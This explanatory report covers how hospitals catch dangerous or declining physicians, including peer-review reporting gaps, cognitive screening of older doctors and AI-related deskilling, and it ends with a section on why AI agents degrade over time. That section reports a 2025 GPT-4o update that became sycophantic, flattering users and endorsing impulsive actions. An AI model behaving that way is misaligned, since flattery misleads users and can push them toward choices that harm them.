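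Speaking up could also mean losing paid work. A group of pathologists lost Paterson's private work after signing the 2007 letter. About a dozen people at the trust told the Inquiry that they knew others had already complained, and for some this was a reason not to complain themselves. One assumed that managers wouldn't listen, since others had already raised the same concerns. So the number of formal complaints understated how many people were worried, and each new manager could mistake the matter for a quarrel among a few colleagues.

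Patients can't easily make up for this silence, because they don't see the findings. When Glidewell chose Duntsch in the spring of 2013, he found four- and five-star reviews and a promotional video. Methodist's report was already in the data bank, but the public has no access to it.

### How often do hospitals report?

Before the data bank opened in 1990, the federal government expected about 5,000 reports a year on hospital privileges, and the health care industry expected 10,000. According to Public Citizen's *Hospitals Drop the Ball on Physician Oversight*, hospitals have sent about 650 a year. By December 2007, almost half of hospitals had never sent one.

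The share of hospitals that had never filed a report had been about 75% at the end of 1993, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General. The decline since then doesn't by itself show that hospitals became more willing to report, because a hospital permanently leaves this group when it files its first report.

The newest figure comes from Robert Oshel, a former associate director of the data bank. In The AdvoKayte Podcast's *How “Dr. Death” Got Away With It* (2025), he says that only about half of US hospitals have ever reported a privileges action. Van Wey hosts the podcast, and Oshel, who retired in 2008, may have been repeating the older figure. If his figure is current, almost none of the hospitals that had never reported by 2007 have done so since.

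A hospital that files no reports isn't necessarily hiding anything. The American Hospital Association, in a statement that Good Morning America quoted, rejected the idea that the number of reports shows whether patients are in danger. Singh, in *Are clinical privileges action reports to the NPDB linked with hospital characteristics?*, found that the odds of reporting were about nine times as high for hospitals with at least 400 beds as for those with fewer than 100. A small hospital with a few dozen physicians could go many years without having to restrict anyone. It may also avoid restricting physicians because losing one surgeon would hurt it more than it would a larger hospital, and because every possible reviewer is a friend or a rival. Singh's figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

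Oshel says that 1.8% of physicians account for half of all the money paid out for malpractice, and that only 6% of those physicians have ever had a hospital act against their privileges. Some of them probably work in risky specialties where a single injury can cost millions, so high payments don't prove incompetence. Still, 6% is low for a group with such large payouts.

Even when hospitals do report, state boards often take no action. Public Citizen (2011) found 10,672 physicians in the data bank whose hospitals had revoked or restricted their privileges. Of these, 55% had never faced action against their licenses.

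### Reviews in bad faith

Physicians also complain that hospitals use peer review to punish people who have done nothing wrong. The best-known American example is *Patrick v. Burget*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1988. Timothy Patrick, a surgeon in Astoria, Oregon, had turned down a partnership in the town's main clinic and opened a competing practice. Doctors from the clinic dominated the staff of the only hospital in town and began a review that could have ended his privileges there. He resigned before it finished and sued. A jury awarded him $650,000 for antitrust violations, and the trial court tripled the award. The Supreme Court ruled that Oregon's peer review system didn't shield the doctors from liability.

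By then Congress had passed the Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986, which also created the data bank. It protects reviewers from most claims for damages if they:

- reasonably believed that they were improving the quality of care
- made a reasonable effort to learn the facts
- gave the physician adequate notice and a fair hearing
- reasonably believed that the facts justified the action

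Courts presume that reviewers met these conditions unless the physician shows otherwise. The protection doesn't cover civil rights claims, but it is still broad because courts generally ask whether the reviewers' beliefs were reasonable and give little weight to their motives. A physician who can prove that a rival wanted her removed may therefore lose if her file also contains some real errors, and most surgeons' files eventually do.

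The consequences can follow her to other hospitals. *Doe v Rodgers Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2023), an appeal to the Supreme Court, argues that a data bank report largely shuts a physician out of the profession and that the government reviews disputed reports without due process. The petition gives only one side's case, but the worry about careers is reasonable. It also helps explain the Texas board's caution, since an innocent surgeon would want the same slow process that let Duntsch keep operating.

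People who report a colleague may find themselves under review. After the 2007 letter about Paterson, the trust moved one of the doctors who had raised concerns to another part of the organization. Britain's General Medical Council, which licenses doctors, later investigated four of the doctors who had complained, because they had worked alongside Paterson. The Inquiry didn't think their complaints had directly caused the investigations, but one of the doctors noted bitterly that consultants who had never reported anything had been left alone.

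No reliable count of bad-faith reviews seems to exist, so it's hard to say whether hospitals more often punish good physicians or protect bad ones. Outside reviewers can help with both problems because they have less reason to spare a friend or harm a competitor. However, Heart of England brought in outside surgeons twice, and Paterson kept operating because it was still up to managers to act on the surgeons' reports.

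### What reforms have changed

The data bank now asks hospitals to attest that they have made every required query and report, according to NPDB's *Hospitals*. This may catch hospitals that forget to report, but it is less effective against those that avoid reporting. According to the NPDB, the hospital generally decides whether a physician's conduct could harm patients and so makes an action reportable. Oshel describes hospitals imposing 29-day suspensions to stay under the 30-day reporting threshold. Such a hospital can truthfully attest that it has reported everything required.

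The Hospitalist (2023) reported that Public Citizen has proposed opening the data bank to patients. With that access, Glidewell could have found the report on Duntsch. But making reports public would also do more harm to the physicians named in them, including those whose hospitals had acted in bad faith, and might make hospitals even more eager to negotiate resignations.

England has done more to connect institutions. Regulations from 2010 require senior doctors called responsible officers to evaluate other doctors' fitness to practice and to share concerns with their counterparts wherever else those doctors work. Nuffield, a private hospital group, told the Paterson Inquiry that when either the NHS or the private sector suspends a doctor, the other now almost always does too. But other witnesses described uneven communication, and NHS England doubted that the regulations alone would prevent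 a similar case.

NHS trusts must also have "freedom to speak up guardians," who advise staff with concerns. Organizations praised them to the Inquiry, but two clinicians who had worked with Paterson had barely or never heard of them. Regulators said the system had improved enough to identify another Paterson. The clinicians the Inquiry met, who were better placed to know whether staff would speak up, thought something similar could still happen.

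The Inquiry recommended suspending any professional under investigation who might endanger patients, and telling every other institution where that person works. It also called for a single public record of each consultant's practice across the NHS and private hospitals, including how often and how recently they had performed each procedure. The UK government accepted most of the 15 recommendations in principle in December 2021 and reported significant progress a year later. Outsiders have trouble checking such claims. In 2026 the Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the regulators of British health professionals, wrote that the UK still had no coherent system for tracking whether anyone carries out the recommendations of health inquiries.

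## How do hospitals deal with gradual loss of skill?

Christopher Duntsch was dangerous from his first weeks at Baylor, and the surgeons assisting him could see it. It is harder to notice when a surgeon who has been good for thirty years slowly gets worse. Her work changes little from one review to the next, and her colleagues remember her at her best.

Physicians lose skill for several reasons, and a check that reveals one kind of loss can miss another.

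| Cause | Example | Check most likely to reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Disuse | A surgeon who used to do an operation every week now does it twice a year | A count of recent cases, or a proctor at the next one |
| Outdated knowledge | An internist prescribes a drug that later trials discredited | Comparison with current guidelines, or a knowledge test |
| Illness or cognitive decline | A surgeon hesitates over steps she used to do automatically | Comparison with her own earlier work, or a medical evaluation |
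| Reliance on automation | A physician finds fewer growths in the colon when the AI that marks them is off | A period of work with the AI off |

The causes can overlap. A physician with early dementia may cut back her hours and then also lose skill from lack of practice.

### Why a yearly comparison with colleagues can miss a slow decline

Suppose a department's physicians find a precancerous growth in 30% of colonoscopies on average, and the department starts a focused review of anyone who falls below 20%. One physician starts at 40% and loses two percentage points a year. After five years, he finds growths in a quarter fewer colonoscopies than he used to, but he matches the department average. He won't fall below 20% until after the tenth year.

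Comparing his results with those from the year before doesn't help much. If he does 300 colonoscopies a year, chance alone typically moves his rate by about four points from one year to the next, which easily hides a two-point loss. But if the department compares his sixth year with his first, it sees successful examinations fall from 120 to 90. Chance would produce a drop that large less than 1% of the time.

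The baseline therefore has to stay fixed. At reappointment, the chair at AdventHealth Hendersonville reviews the previous 24 months, in which this physician would lose only about four points. A cumulative chart would detect his decline sooner if it compared him with his own early rate rather than the department's average.

Age-related decline can be even slower than this. A review quoted by the Association of American Medical Colleges found that people's cognitive ability falls by more than 20% on average between ages 40 and 75, or about 0.6% a year if the decline is even. The review also found wide differences between individuals.

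Comparing a physician with his own past record works poorly when medicine has changed and he has kept practicing the same way. If he treats heart attacks exactly as he did in 1990, his record may look steady. Comparing him with his colleagues would probably show the problem, but not if the whole department has declined, because the average declines too. A hospital needs both comparisons and an outside standard.

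### Does care get worse with age?

*The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) reviewed 59 articles that related physicians' age or years in practice to their knowledge or quality of care. In 32 of the articles' 62 evaluations, longer-serving physicians did worse on every measure. In another 13, they did worse on some measures and no differently on the rest. Thirteen evaluations found no relationship, two found that performance rose and later fell, and two found a lasting advantage for experience.

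The pattern was most consistent for knowledge: younger or more recently trained physicians did better in all 12 evaluations. One surveyed 1,211 physicians about treatments for heart attacks. Those under 40 were more likely to believe in treatments that trials had shown to save lives, such as aspirin, and less likely to believe in preventive lidocaine, which trials had discredited.

The results for patients' health were more mixed. Of seven evaluations, two found consistently worse outcomes with more experienced physicians, two found worse outcomes on some measures, and three found no relationship. The strongest evaluation covered 39,007 heart attack patients, and mortality was 0.5% higher for each year since the physician had graduated from medical school.

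Choudhry and colleagues think the most likely explanation for the differences between older and younger physicians is that physicians acquire a "toolkit" during training and don't update it regularly. If so, much of the problem is outdated knowledge, which a physician can fix. They also acknowledge that the differences may be generational. Physicians who trained before evidence-based medicine became common may always have practiced differently. Most of this research compared older and younger physicians at a single point in time, so it can't show that anyone got worse.

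A later review, *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality*, found no clear link between experience and quality overall, but found that more experienced physicians provided safer care, particularly in surgery.

Older physicians may also treat sicker patients, which would make them look worse than they are. *Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US* (Tsugawa, Newhouse and colleagues, 2017) reduced this problem by studying hospitalists. They treat only hospital patients and usually work scheduled shifts, so a patient's hospitalist depends mostly on who is on duty. The study compared physicians within the same hospital, adjusting for their patients' conditions, and covered 736,537 Medicare admissions and 18,854 hospitalists.

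| Hospitalist's age | Patients who died within 30 days |
|---|---|
| Under 40 | 10.8% |
| 40–49 | 11.1% |
| 50–59 | 11.3% |
| 60 and over | 12.1% |

The gap between the youngest and oldest groups is one extra death for every 77 admissions. That matters a great deal across a country, but a hospital could hardly detect it in one physician's results. A hospitalist with 200 admissions a year would expect about 22 deaths, and that number commonly varies by four or five by chance, while the age gap adds fewer than three.

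Tsugawa and colleagues found that age mattered much less among busy hospitalists. Among those with under about 90 admissions a year, each additional ten years of age was associated with 19% higher odds that a patient would die. In the middle group, the odds were 6% higher. Among those with more than about 200 admissions a year, age showed no relationship with mortality, and this group also had the lowest mortality of the three.

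Regular practice may protect older physicians from decline. But physicians who are already ill or struggling may also choose to see fewer patients. The study can't separate these explanations, so a hospital that responded by giving its older hospitalists more patients might be making a mistake.

For surgeons, the relationship may reverse. *Age and sex of surgeons and mortality of older surgical patients* (Tsugawa, Jena and colleagues, 2018) found slightly lower mortality among the patients of older surgeons, at 6.3% for surgeons aged 60 and over against 6.6% for those under 40. But a meta-analysis, *Association between surgeon age and postoperative complications/mortality*, found mortality about 14% higher with old surgeons than with middle-aged ones, though the studies it combined varied a lot and there was no significant difference in major complications.

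Selection may explain some of this disagreement. A surgeon whose hands or judgment are failing may stop operating or take only easy cases, so those still doing major surgery at 65 are probably better than average for their age. A hospital can learn almost nothing about a particular 72-year-old surgeon from a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point between age groups, so it would have to examine her when her privileges come up for renewal.

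### Cognitive screening at Yale New Haven Hospital

Since 2016, Yale New Haven Hospital has required every clinician aged 70 or over who seeks appointment or reappointment to take eye and neuropsychological tests. *Cognitive testing of older clinicians prior to recredentialing* (Cooney and Balcezak, 2020) reports the results for the first 141 people, 125 of them physicians.

In the process described in *How Yale's Flagship Hospital Determines Aging Clinicians' Fitness to Practice* (Cheney, 2020), a neuropsychologist gives each clinician 16 short tests of abilities such as memory, attention and decisions under time pressure. Together, the tests take 50 to 90 minutes. The neuropsychologist then reviews the results in a committee with the current and previous chief medical officers and a specialist in the care of older people. There is no single pass mark, and a clinician with a worrying result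 may have a much longer examination before the committee reaches a view.

| Result | Clinicians | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Within normal limits | 81 | Usual reappointment process, with another screening in two years |
| Slightly below normal, or weak in one or two abilities | 34 | Recommended for renewal, with another screening in one year |
| Not able to practice independently | 18 | Stopped practicing or accepted proctored work |

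Cheney gives no outcome for the other eight.

All 18 clinicians in the last group were seeking reappointment, so the hospital's ordinary reviews had not already removed them. This is the best argument for screening. But the published results don't show whether these clinicians' patients had done worse than other clinicians' patients. *Physicians and Cognitive Decline*, a 2022 article in the Journal of Medical Regulation, concluded that no testing protocol had consistently predicted whether a physician can provide good care, and noted that experts hadn't established how much impairment endangers patients. Some of the 18 may have been dangerous, and others may have given up work they could still do safely.

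Other hospitals have had different results. KFF Health News' *When the Doctor Needs a Checkup* reports that Hartford HealthCare, also in Connecticut, found some cognitive impairment in 14.4% of 160 practitioners. UVA Health in Virginia has screened about 200 since 2011, and the results significantly changed the practice or privileges of only four. The programs may have used different tests, or UVA may have been slower to act on poor results. Some older physicians also retire rather than take the tests, so the number who fail may understate how many careers a program ends.

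Hospitals can also find impaired physicians through voluntary screening and reports from colleagues, which most national medical organizations recommend, but each method has a weakness. Physicians in decline may be the last to realize it, and *Physicians and Cognitive Decline* cites a 2009 survey in which only 67% of doctors who knew of an incompetent colleague had reported it.

Sometimes a colleague with enough authority intervenes. KFF Health News describes a 78-year-old cancer surgeon who, during operations, seemed unsure how to continue unless his assistants prompted him. His chief of surgery refused to approve his renewal until he had an evaluation. A two-day assessment in Baltimore found mild cognitive impairment. His hospital then stopped him from operating but let him keep seeing patients in the clinic.

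### The age-discrimination lawsuit

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, sued Yale New Haven in February 2020. *Court Ruling in Yale Hospital's Late Career Practitioner Policy* (Gay, 2020) explains that the agency accuses the hospital of breaking two laws. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act generally bars employers from treating workers differently because of age. The Americans with Disabilities Act limits medical examinations of employees to those that are job-related and "consistent with business necessity."

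The EEOC objects that the hospital tests people solely because they have turned 70, even if they show no sign of a problem. The hospital can defend the age rule if age is a genuine qualification for safe work. It argues that assessing older clinicians individually, without such a rule, would be impossible or highly impractical.

In 2022 the EEOC told the court that the hospital had admitted having no evidence that its policy of testing older doctors made patients safer (Bloomberg Law, *Yale Lacks Proof Testing Older Doctors Aided Safety, EEOC Says*, 2022). The EEOC thought this defeated the hospital's defense, but the court refused to let the agency seek an early partial judgment on that basis (Bloomberg Law, *EEOC Loses Bid for Quick Win on Yale’s Testing of Older Doctors*, 2022).

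In October 2026 the judge rejected both sides' requests to win without a trial and cleared the case to proceed, according to *Yale New Haven Hospital can't ditch lawsuit over age-biased physician test* (Colvin, 2026). The two sides agree that age is the strongest single indicator of cognitive decline and that the decline can be hard to detect, according to *EEOC Lawsuit Against Yale for Age Discrimination Will Proceed* (Employment Practices Solutions, 2026). They disagree about whether the tests are vital to patient safety and whether they are too broad. The trial will have to settle whether turning 70 is a legitimate proxy for being less safe.

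Yale New Haven has kept its program, but the suit has already affected other hospitals. KFF Health News reports that Hartford HealthCare and Driscoll Children's Hospital in Texas paused or ended their programs. Thomas Gallagher, a physician who studies late-career practice, guessed that as many as 200 of the more than 6,000 US hospitals have had such programs.

A hospital could avoid being accused of age discrimination by testing all its physicians, but this would be expensive and would find few problems among those in their forties. It could also examine physicians' work instead of their cognition. Ontario does this for doctors at age 70 and every five years afterward, and Manitoba audits them at 75. *Physicians and Cognitive Decline* reports that peer assessors in an Ontario program found gross deficiencies in the practices of 9% of doctors aged 49 or younger, 16% of those aged 50 to 74,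 and 22% of those over 75.

These figures support closer attention to older doctors, but they show the limits of an age rule. More than three-quarters of the oldest group had no gross deficiencies, and a program that began at 75 would miss every deficient doctor in the middle group, which is probably much larger than the oldest.

### Minimum volumes and supervised returns

Hospitals address disuse most directly by setting minimum case volumes. Research on surgical volume supports the general idea, but not any particular one of the different minimums that hospitals set for robotic surgery. *Do older surgeons have safer hands?* describes American research on why patients at busy hospitals are more likely to survive procedures such as open heart surgery and the removal of part of the pancreas. A significant part of the advantage came from how many operations the individual surgeon performed.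 In thyroid surgery, patients of high-volume surgeons had fewer complications and went home sooner.

But good surgeons also attract more referrals, so some may be busy because they are good. Forcing a mediocre surgeon to operate more often might not help her patients as much as these comparisons suggest. A strict minimum also gives a surgeon who is two cases short a reason to operate on someone who could have waited.

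The number of patients a clinician treats matters more in some kinds of work than in others. *Clinician Volume and Outcomes Among Patients Admitted to Nursing Homes* found no meaningful difference in outcomes between patients whose clinicians treated many nursing home residents and those whose clinicians treated few. More than half of the clinicians saw fewer than 10 such patients a year, so a minimum of 10 would have excluded most of them for no clear benefit. Even in surgery, where there is better evidence that volume matters, fairly low minimums would exclude many surgeons and leave some patients without one nearby.

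A physician who has been away from clinical practice entirely, because of illness, family or an administrative job, has no recent cases to count. Hospitals such as Stony Brook and Deaconess supervise her return, treating her somewhat like a new arrival, with a focused review or a proctored case. There is little direct evidence that supervised return improves patients' outcomes. The argument for it is mainly that it is cheap and brief, and takes place when a surgeon who is out of practice is most likely to make mistakes.

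### Knowledge tests and revalidation

Specialty boards, which certify physicians in fields such as surgery or internal medicine, try to catch outdated knowledge. Many now send physicians a few questions at a time instead of relying on one long examination every ten years. The American Board of Internal Medicine, for example, offers 30 questions a quarter over a five-year cycle. Frequent questions can reveal a gap sooner, and the physician can learn from the ones she gets wrong.

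Testing at least addresses a real problem. Choudhry and colleagues' review includes several studies in which older physicians scored lower on recertification examinations, though many of those tested were volunteers. The review also found that common forms of continuing education, such as lectures and printed materials, are largely ineffective.

It is less clear that the tests improve care. The internal medicine board exempted everyone it had certified before 1990 from periodic examinations. In a 2014 study in the medical journal JAMA, Gray and colleagues compared two otherwise similar groups of internists, certified just before and just after the change. The requirement made no significant difference to hospital admissions that good outpatient care can prevent, although costs of care grew slightly less for patients of the internists who were subject to it. The study covered the older system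 of occasional examinations, so the newer quarterly questions might do better.

A knowledge test also can't detect an unsteady hand. A surgeon may answer every question about bowel injuries correctly and still fail to notice one during an operation.

Since December 2012, doctors in the United Kingdom have had to revalidate to keep their licenses, normally every five years. Each doctor has an annual appraisal meant to cover all of their work, including private practice. Doctors also collect feedback from colleagues and patients at least once in each revalidation cycle. The doctor's responsible officer then recommends to the General Medical Council whether the doctor should keep the license, or can ask for a delay if the evidence is incomplete.

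Five years of appraisals could in principle reveal a slow decline better than an annual table of results, because an appraiser can look at how a doctor has changed. But doctors gather much of the material themselves, and most of it doesn't measure technical skill. The feedback has the same weaknesses as the Dutch questionnaires, whose scores were generous and needed many raters to be reliable.

No study appears to have shown that revalidation reduces deaths or complications. Such an effect would be hard to show because every licensed doctor must take part, which leaves no lasting comparison group. A more modest benefit is that revalidation makes it harder for doctors to go years without a formal review of their work.

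### Losing skill by working with AI

Relying on AI is a newer way to lose skill. Some hospitals use software that analyzes the live video during a colonoscopy and draws a box around anything that might be a polyp, a growth that can turn into cancer. Physicians who get used to the boxes might search less carefully themselves.

In a Polish study published in 2025, Budzyń and colleagues tested whether doctors' unaided skill declines after they start working with AI. The study, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, covered 19 experienced endoscopists at four centers and counted only colonoscopies done without AI. In the three months before the centers introduced the AI software, the endoscopists found at least one precancerous growth in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months afterward, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). After adjustment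 for other factors, the odds of finding a growth were 31% lower.

The fall of six percentage points is large enough to matter for patients. It happened across a group, so a department that compared each endoscopist with the current average could have missed it.

The study has serious limits, though. Nobody assigned endoscopists or patients at random, and there was no comparison group of centers without AI. The patients examined without the software after it arrived may have differed from those examined before. The study compared only three months on either side of that change, so seasonal differences could have affected the result. The estimate is also imprecise, and the fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

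A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no loss of skill after endoscopists used AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

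| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the inexperienced group while it was on. After its removal, neither group differed significantly from where it had started.

The Norwegian data don't refute the Polish result. Among experienced endoscopists, they are compatible with odds of detection from 24% lower to 12% higher after AI. The Polish estimate of 31% lower falls just outside that range, but its margin of error extends to 11% lower, so a modest loss would fit both. In the inexperienced group, the average examination in the last phase came nearly a year and a half after the average one in the first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

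The timing of the tests may matter more. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the software is gone. They also point to earlier research in which endoscopists' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was on. If that is the cause, the Polish endoscopists may have picked up a reversible habit of looking less widely.

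The Norwegian results for individuals also show how hard it is to compare physicians with their own past. One experienced endoscopist's rate fell from 36.1% before AI to 28.5% afterward, with more than 200 examinations in each phase. Chance would produce a change at least that large about 7% of the time, so among 13 endoscopists, roughly one such change is expected even if nobody's skill has changed. Another experienced endoscopist's rate nearly doubled, from 14.3% to 27.7%, on fewer cases.

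A hospital that uses this AI software has to decide which skill the privilege covers. If the software is nearly always available, a department may care mainly about how well the endoscopist performs with it. But software breaks down, and the same endoscopist may also work at a clinic that doesn't have it. The hospital can't judge how well she performs without the software from results she got with it, so it would need to switch the software off for some of her examinations and record those results separately.

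## Does an AI agent's performance decline, and why?

An endoscopist who takes a year off will probably be rusty when she returns, but an AI model that goes unused for a year won't be. Its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, are set during training and stay exactly the same while nobody uses it.

The agent built on that model can still get worse. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) put agents through 50 to 200 simulated work sessions without retraining them, and their accuracy generally fell as the sessions went on. Even when the model's weights stay the same, an agent's instructions, tools and memory can change, and so can the work it does. Some of these changes improve agents, sometimes at one task while making them worse at another.

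### Patients and tasks change

An AI agent's overall accuracy can fall because its mix of work changes, even if it handles each kind of task as well as before. Suppose an agent handles 98% of domestic invoices correctly but only 80% of foreign ones. If foreign invoices grow from 10% to 30% of the work, its overall accuracy falls from 96.2% to 92.6%. Hospitals face the same problem. An interviewee in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026) says emergency patients since COVID-19 "are not the same patients they were pre-COVID-19." Case-mix adjustment can separate the effect of such changes from a real loss of skill, as it does for surgeons.

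The right way to do a task can also change. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) tested 20 models in 18 environments, each a series of 16, 24 or 32 tasks. Agents that could build up experience from earlier tasks improved over the series, while agents without it continued to do poorly. In the 24-task environments, performance dropped at the 9th and 17th tasks, when conditions changed, and then recovered. A company that looked only at the average for the whole series, or only at the last few tasks, could miss both drops.

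### Medical knowledge moves on

A model doesn't know about guidelines published after its training data ends unless someone supplies them. It may also know less about medical findings from the years shortly before that date than about older ones. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) tested several models on about 16,500 medical questions and found that average scores were lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year. The models may have seen less text about recent findings, or the newer questions may have been harder.

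Giving the model the new guideline helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,709 revisions to clinical recommendations and showed 14 models each old recommendation with evidence from the updated guideline. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognized 98.0% of the revisions and gave a clinically correct answer for 91.6%, but it fully applied only 77.9%. In the other cases, it might, for example, have recommended the right drug but left out a condition on who should get it.

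Replacing one recommendation with another was especially hard for Qwen3-4B, a small model that the researchers studied in more detail. It recognized 94.5% of these replacements but fully applied 41.1%. Instructing it to prioritize the new evidence reduced the share of answers with outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3%, but did not significantly change how often it fully applied a revision.

Another AI model graded the main results, but two clinicians also checked 300 answers. Of the 144 they judged incomplete, fewer than half (61) were clinically wrong. A hospital that updates its agent's reference library therefore still has to check whether the agent's recommendations have changed as they should.

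### The supplier replaces or retunes the model

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model for responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

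Before its release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

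The *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* reports that the sycophantic version never reached companies that connected their own software directly to OpenAI's models. A chatbot and a company's agent can therefore run different models under the same name.

Most updates are meant to improve a model, and many do. *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions* tested GPT-4 on the same 191 practice questions for the British medical licensing exam in June 2023 and December 2024. Its score rose from 88.0% to 93.7% with multiple-choice options and from 68.1% to 81.7% without them. In *Large language model processing capabilities of ChatGPT 4.0*, GPT-4o's average score for cancer treatment recommendations rose from 0.5 in August 2024 to 0.88 a year later, though on only four cases. *Performance stability despite iteration* (Wang, Qin and Wu, 2026) compared older and newer versions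 of DeepSeek and ChatGPT on China's licensing exam and reported stable performance.

However, a higher average can hide new mistakes. *Assessing ChatGPT-v4 for Guideline-Concordant Inflammatory Bowel Disease* asked ChatGPT-4 the same questions three times over 180 days. ChatGPT-4 answered 47 of 51 yes-or-no questions correctly at the start and 50 at the end, but its multiple-choice score ended lower than it started. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* tested three chatbots on the same 12 scenarios in April 2024 and March 2025. ChatGPT changed its answer in four, Copilot in five and Gemini in seven. Some of the new answers followed the guidelines more closely and others less closely.

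Researchers call it a negative flip when an old version of a model gets something right and its replacement gets it wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted negative flips in five updates to small open models. On one set of programming problems, the old versions each solved 43 to 125, and their replacements failed 10 to 17 of those. They also looked for a warning sign of these failures, such as low confidence in the new answer, but none worked for every task and update. Larger models may be more consistent, but a company shouldn't assume so.

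The number of flips also depends on the agent's instructions. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. For nearly all model families, switching versions made more correct judgments wrong with a detailed rubric than with a simpler prompt. Instructions that a company has tuned for one model may therefore work less well with the next.

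Customers don't always know that an update has happened. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, found that the name "deepseek-chat" had covered ten releases in 19 months. All nine AI suppliers they examined had dated or numbered versions, so a customer can often stay with one. But none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one in the published safety tests. Suppliers eventually retire old versions, so a customer can usually postpone a replacement but not avoid it.

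### Instructions, tools and serving software change

In August 2025, users began complaining that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse. The company found three faults in the software that runs the models. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the software sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code in some answers, and chose lower-quality responses too often. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that the routing fault affected 16% of requests at its worst point.

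Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's notice about two of the problems with Claude's output quality. One affected Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4 and got worse in its final week. The other affected Sonnet 4 and a smaller model from August 26 to September 5. On September 12, Anthropic reported in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the root causes. Users noticed the problems before Anthropic did, and the company admitted that it had taken too long to notice them.

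Something similar happened in spring 2026 to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes:

| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| A bug kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour | March 26 to April 10 | The agent repeated itself and lost track of why it was doing things |
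| A new instruction limited the length of its messages | April 16 to April 20 | Scores on one test of coding quality fell by 3% |

The first change deliberately traded some quality for speed, and Anthropic told users about it. The other two got through the company's checks. The bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and use by Anthropic's own staff, and the company needed more than a week to find the cause. The length limit had gone through weeks of testing, and Anthropic found the damage only when it ran a broader set of tests during the investigation.

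Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but at first couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in user feedback. The three changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints didn't fit a single pattern. Meanwhile, InfoQ (2026) reports, a user, Stella Laurenzo, analyzed 6,852 of her session files, containing 234,760 actions, and found that the agent had shifted from studying code before changing it to editing right away. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in her analysis, but the symptoms it describes closely match those she found.

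The software around a model can matter as much as the model. *MedSkill-E²* (Hua, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 154 medical tasks in two agent programs, Claude Code and Codex, and gave them written procedures for the tasks. When the agents decided for themselves how to use the procedures, they averaged 26.5% in Claude Code and 50.3% in Codex, and one model's scores differed by 39 points between the two programs. When the researchers told the agents to read and follow the procedures, the average rose to 82.3% and the two programs scored nearly the same.

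These differences are probably larger than in ordinary work, because the researchers deliberately chose many tasks where an agent had failed to use the procedure by itself. Even so, a company that moves an agent to a different program without changing the model shouldn't rely on the agent's old test results.

### Memory accumulates

Many agents keep notes from one session to the next. These notes help an agent do its job, but they can also introduce errors. Zhu and colleagues describe four ways this happens, which would look like this for an invoice agent:

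- **Compression:** the agent shortens its notes and drops a supplier's discount for early payment.
- **Interference:** it has notes on two suppliers with similar names and retrieves the wrong one.
- **Revision:** a supplier changes its bank account, but the agent uses the old one.
- **Maintenance:** the company replaces the model that maintains the notes, and facts disappear from them.

The fourth problem depends on how the memory works. In the tests, replacing the model led to losses when that model rewrote the notes, but had almost no effect on systems that searched stored records.

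Any of the four errors might cause the agent to send a payment to the wrong place or for the wrong amount, so the company needs to find out which one it has. Zhu and colleagues first give the agent the relevant entries from its own notes. If it now answers correctly, the problem was its search. If it still fails, they give it the relevant passages from the original conversations. If it then answers correctly, the notes had lost or distorted the information. If it fails even then, the model is misusing information it has.

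An agent's earlier conclusions can also make its later ones less accurate. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) had eight models make repeated predictions about 2,000 patients as new information arrived. Carrying earlier judgments forward increased the average error in all eight models, by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points, compared with starting fresh each time. Among the individual predictions whose accuracy changed, 53% to 60% got worse, depending on the model, and the rest improved.

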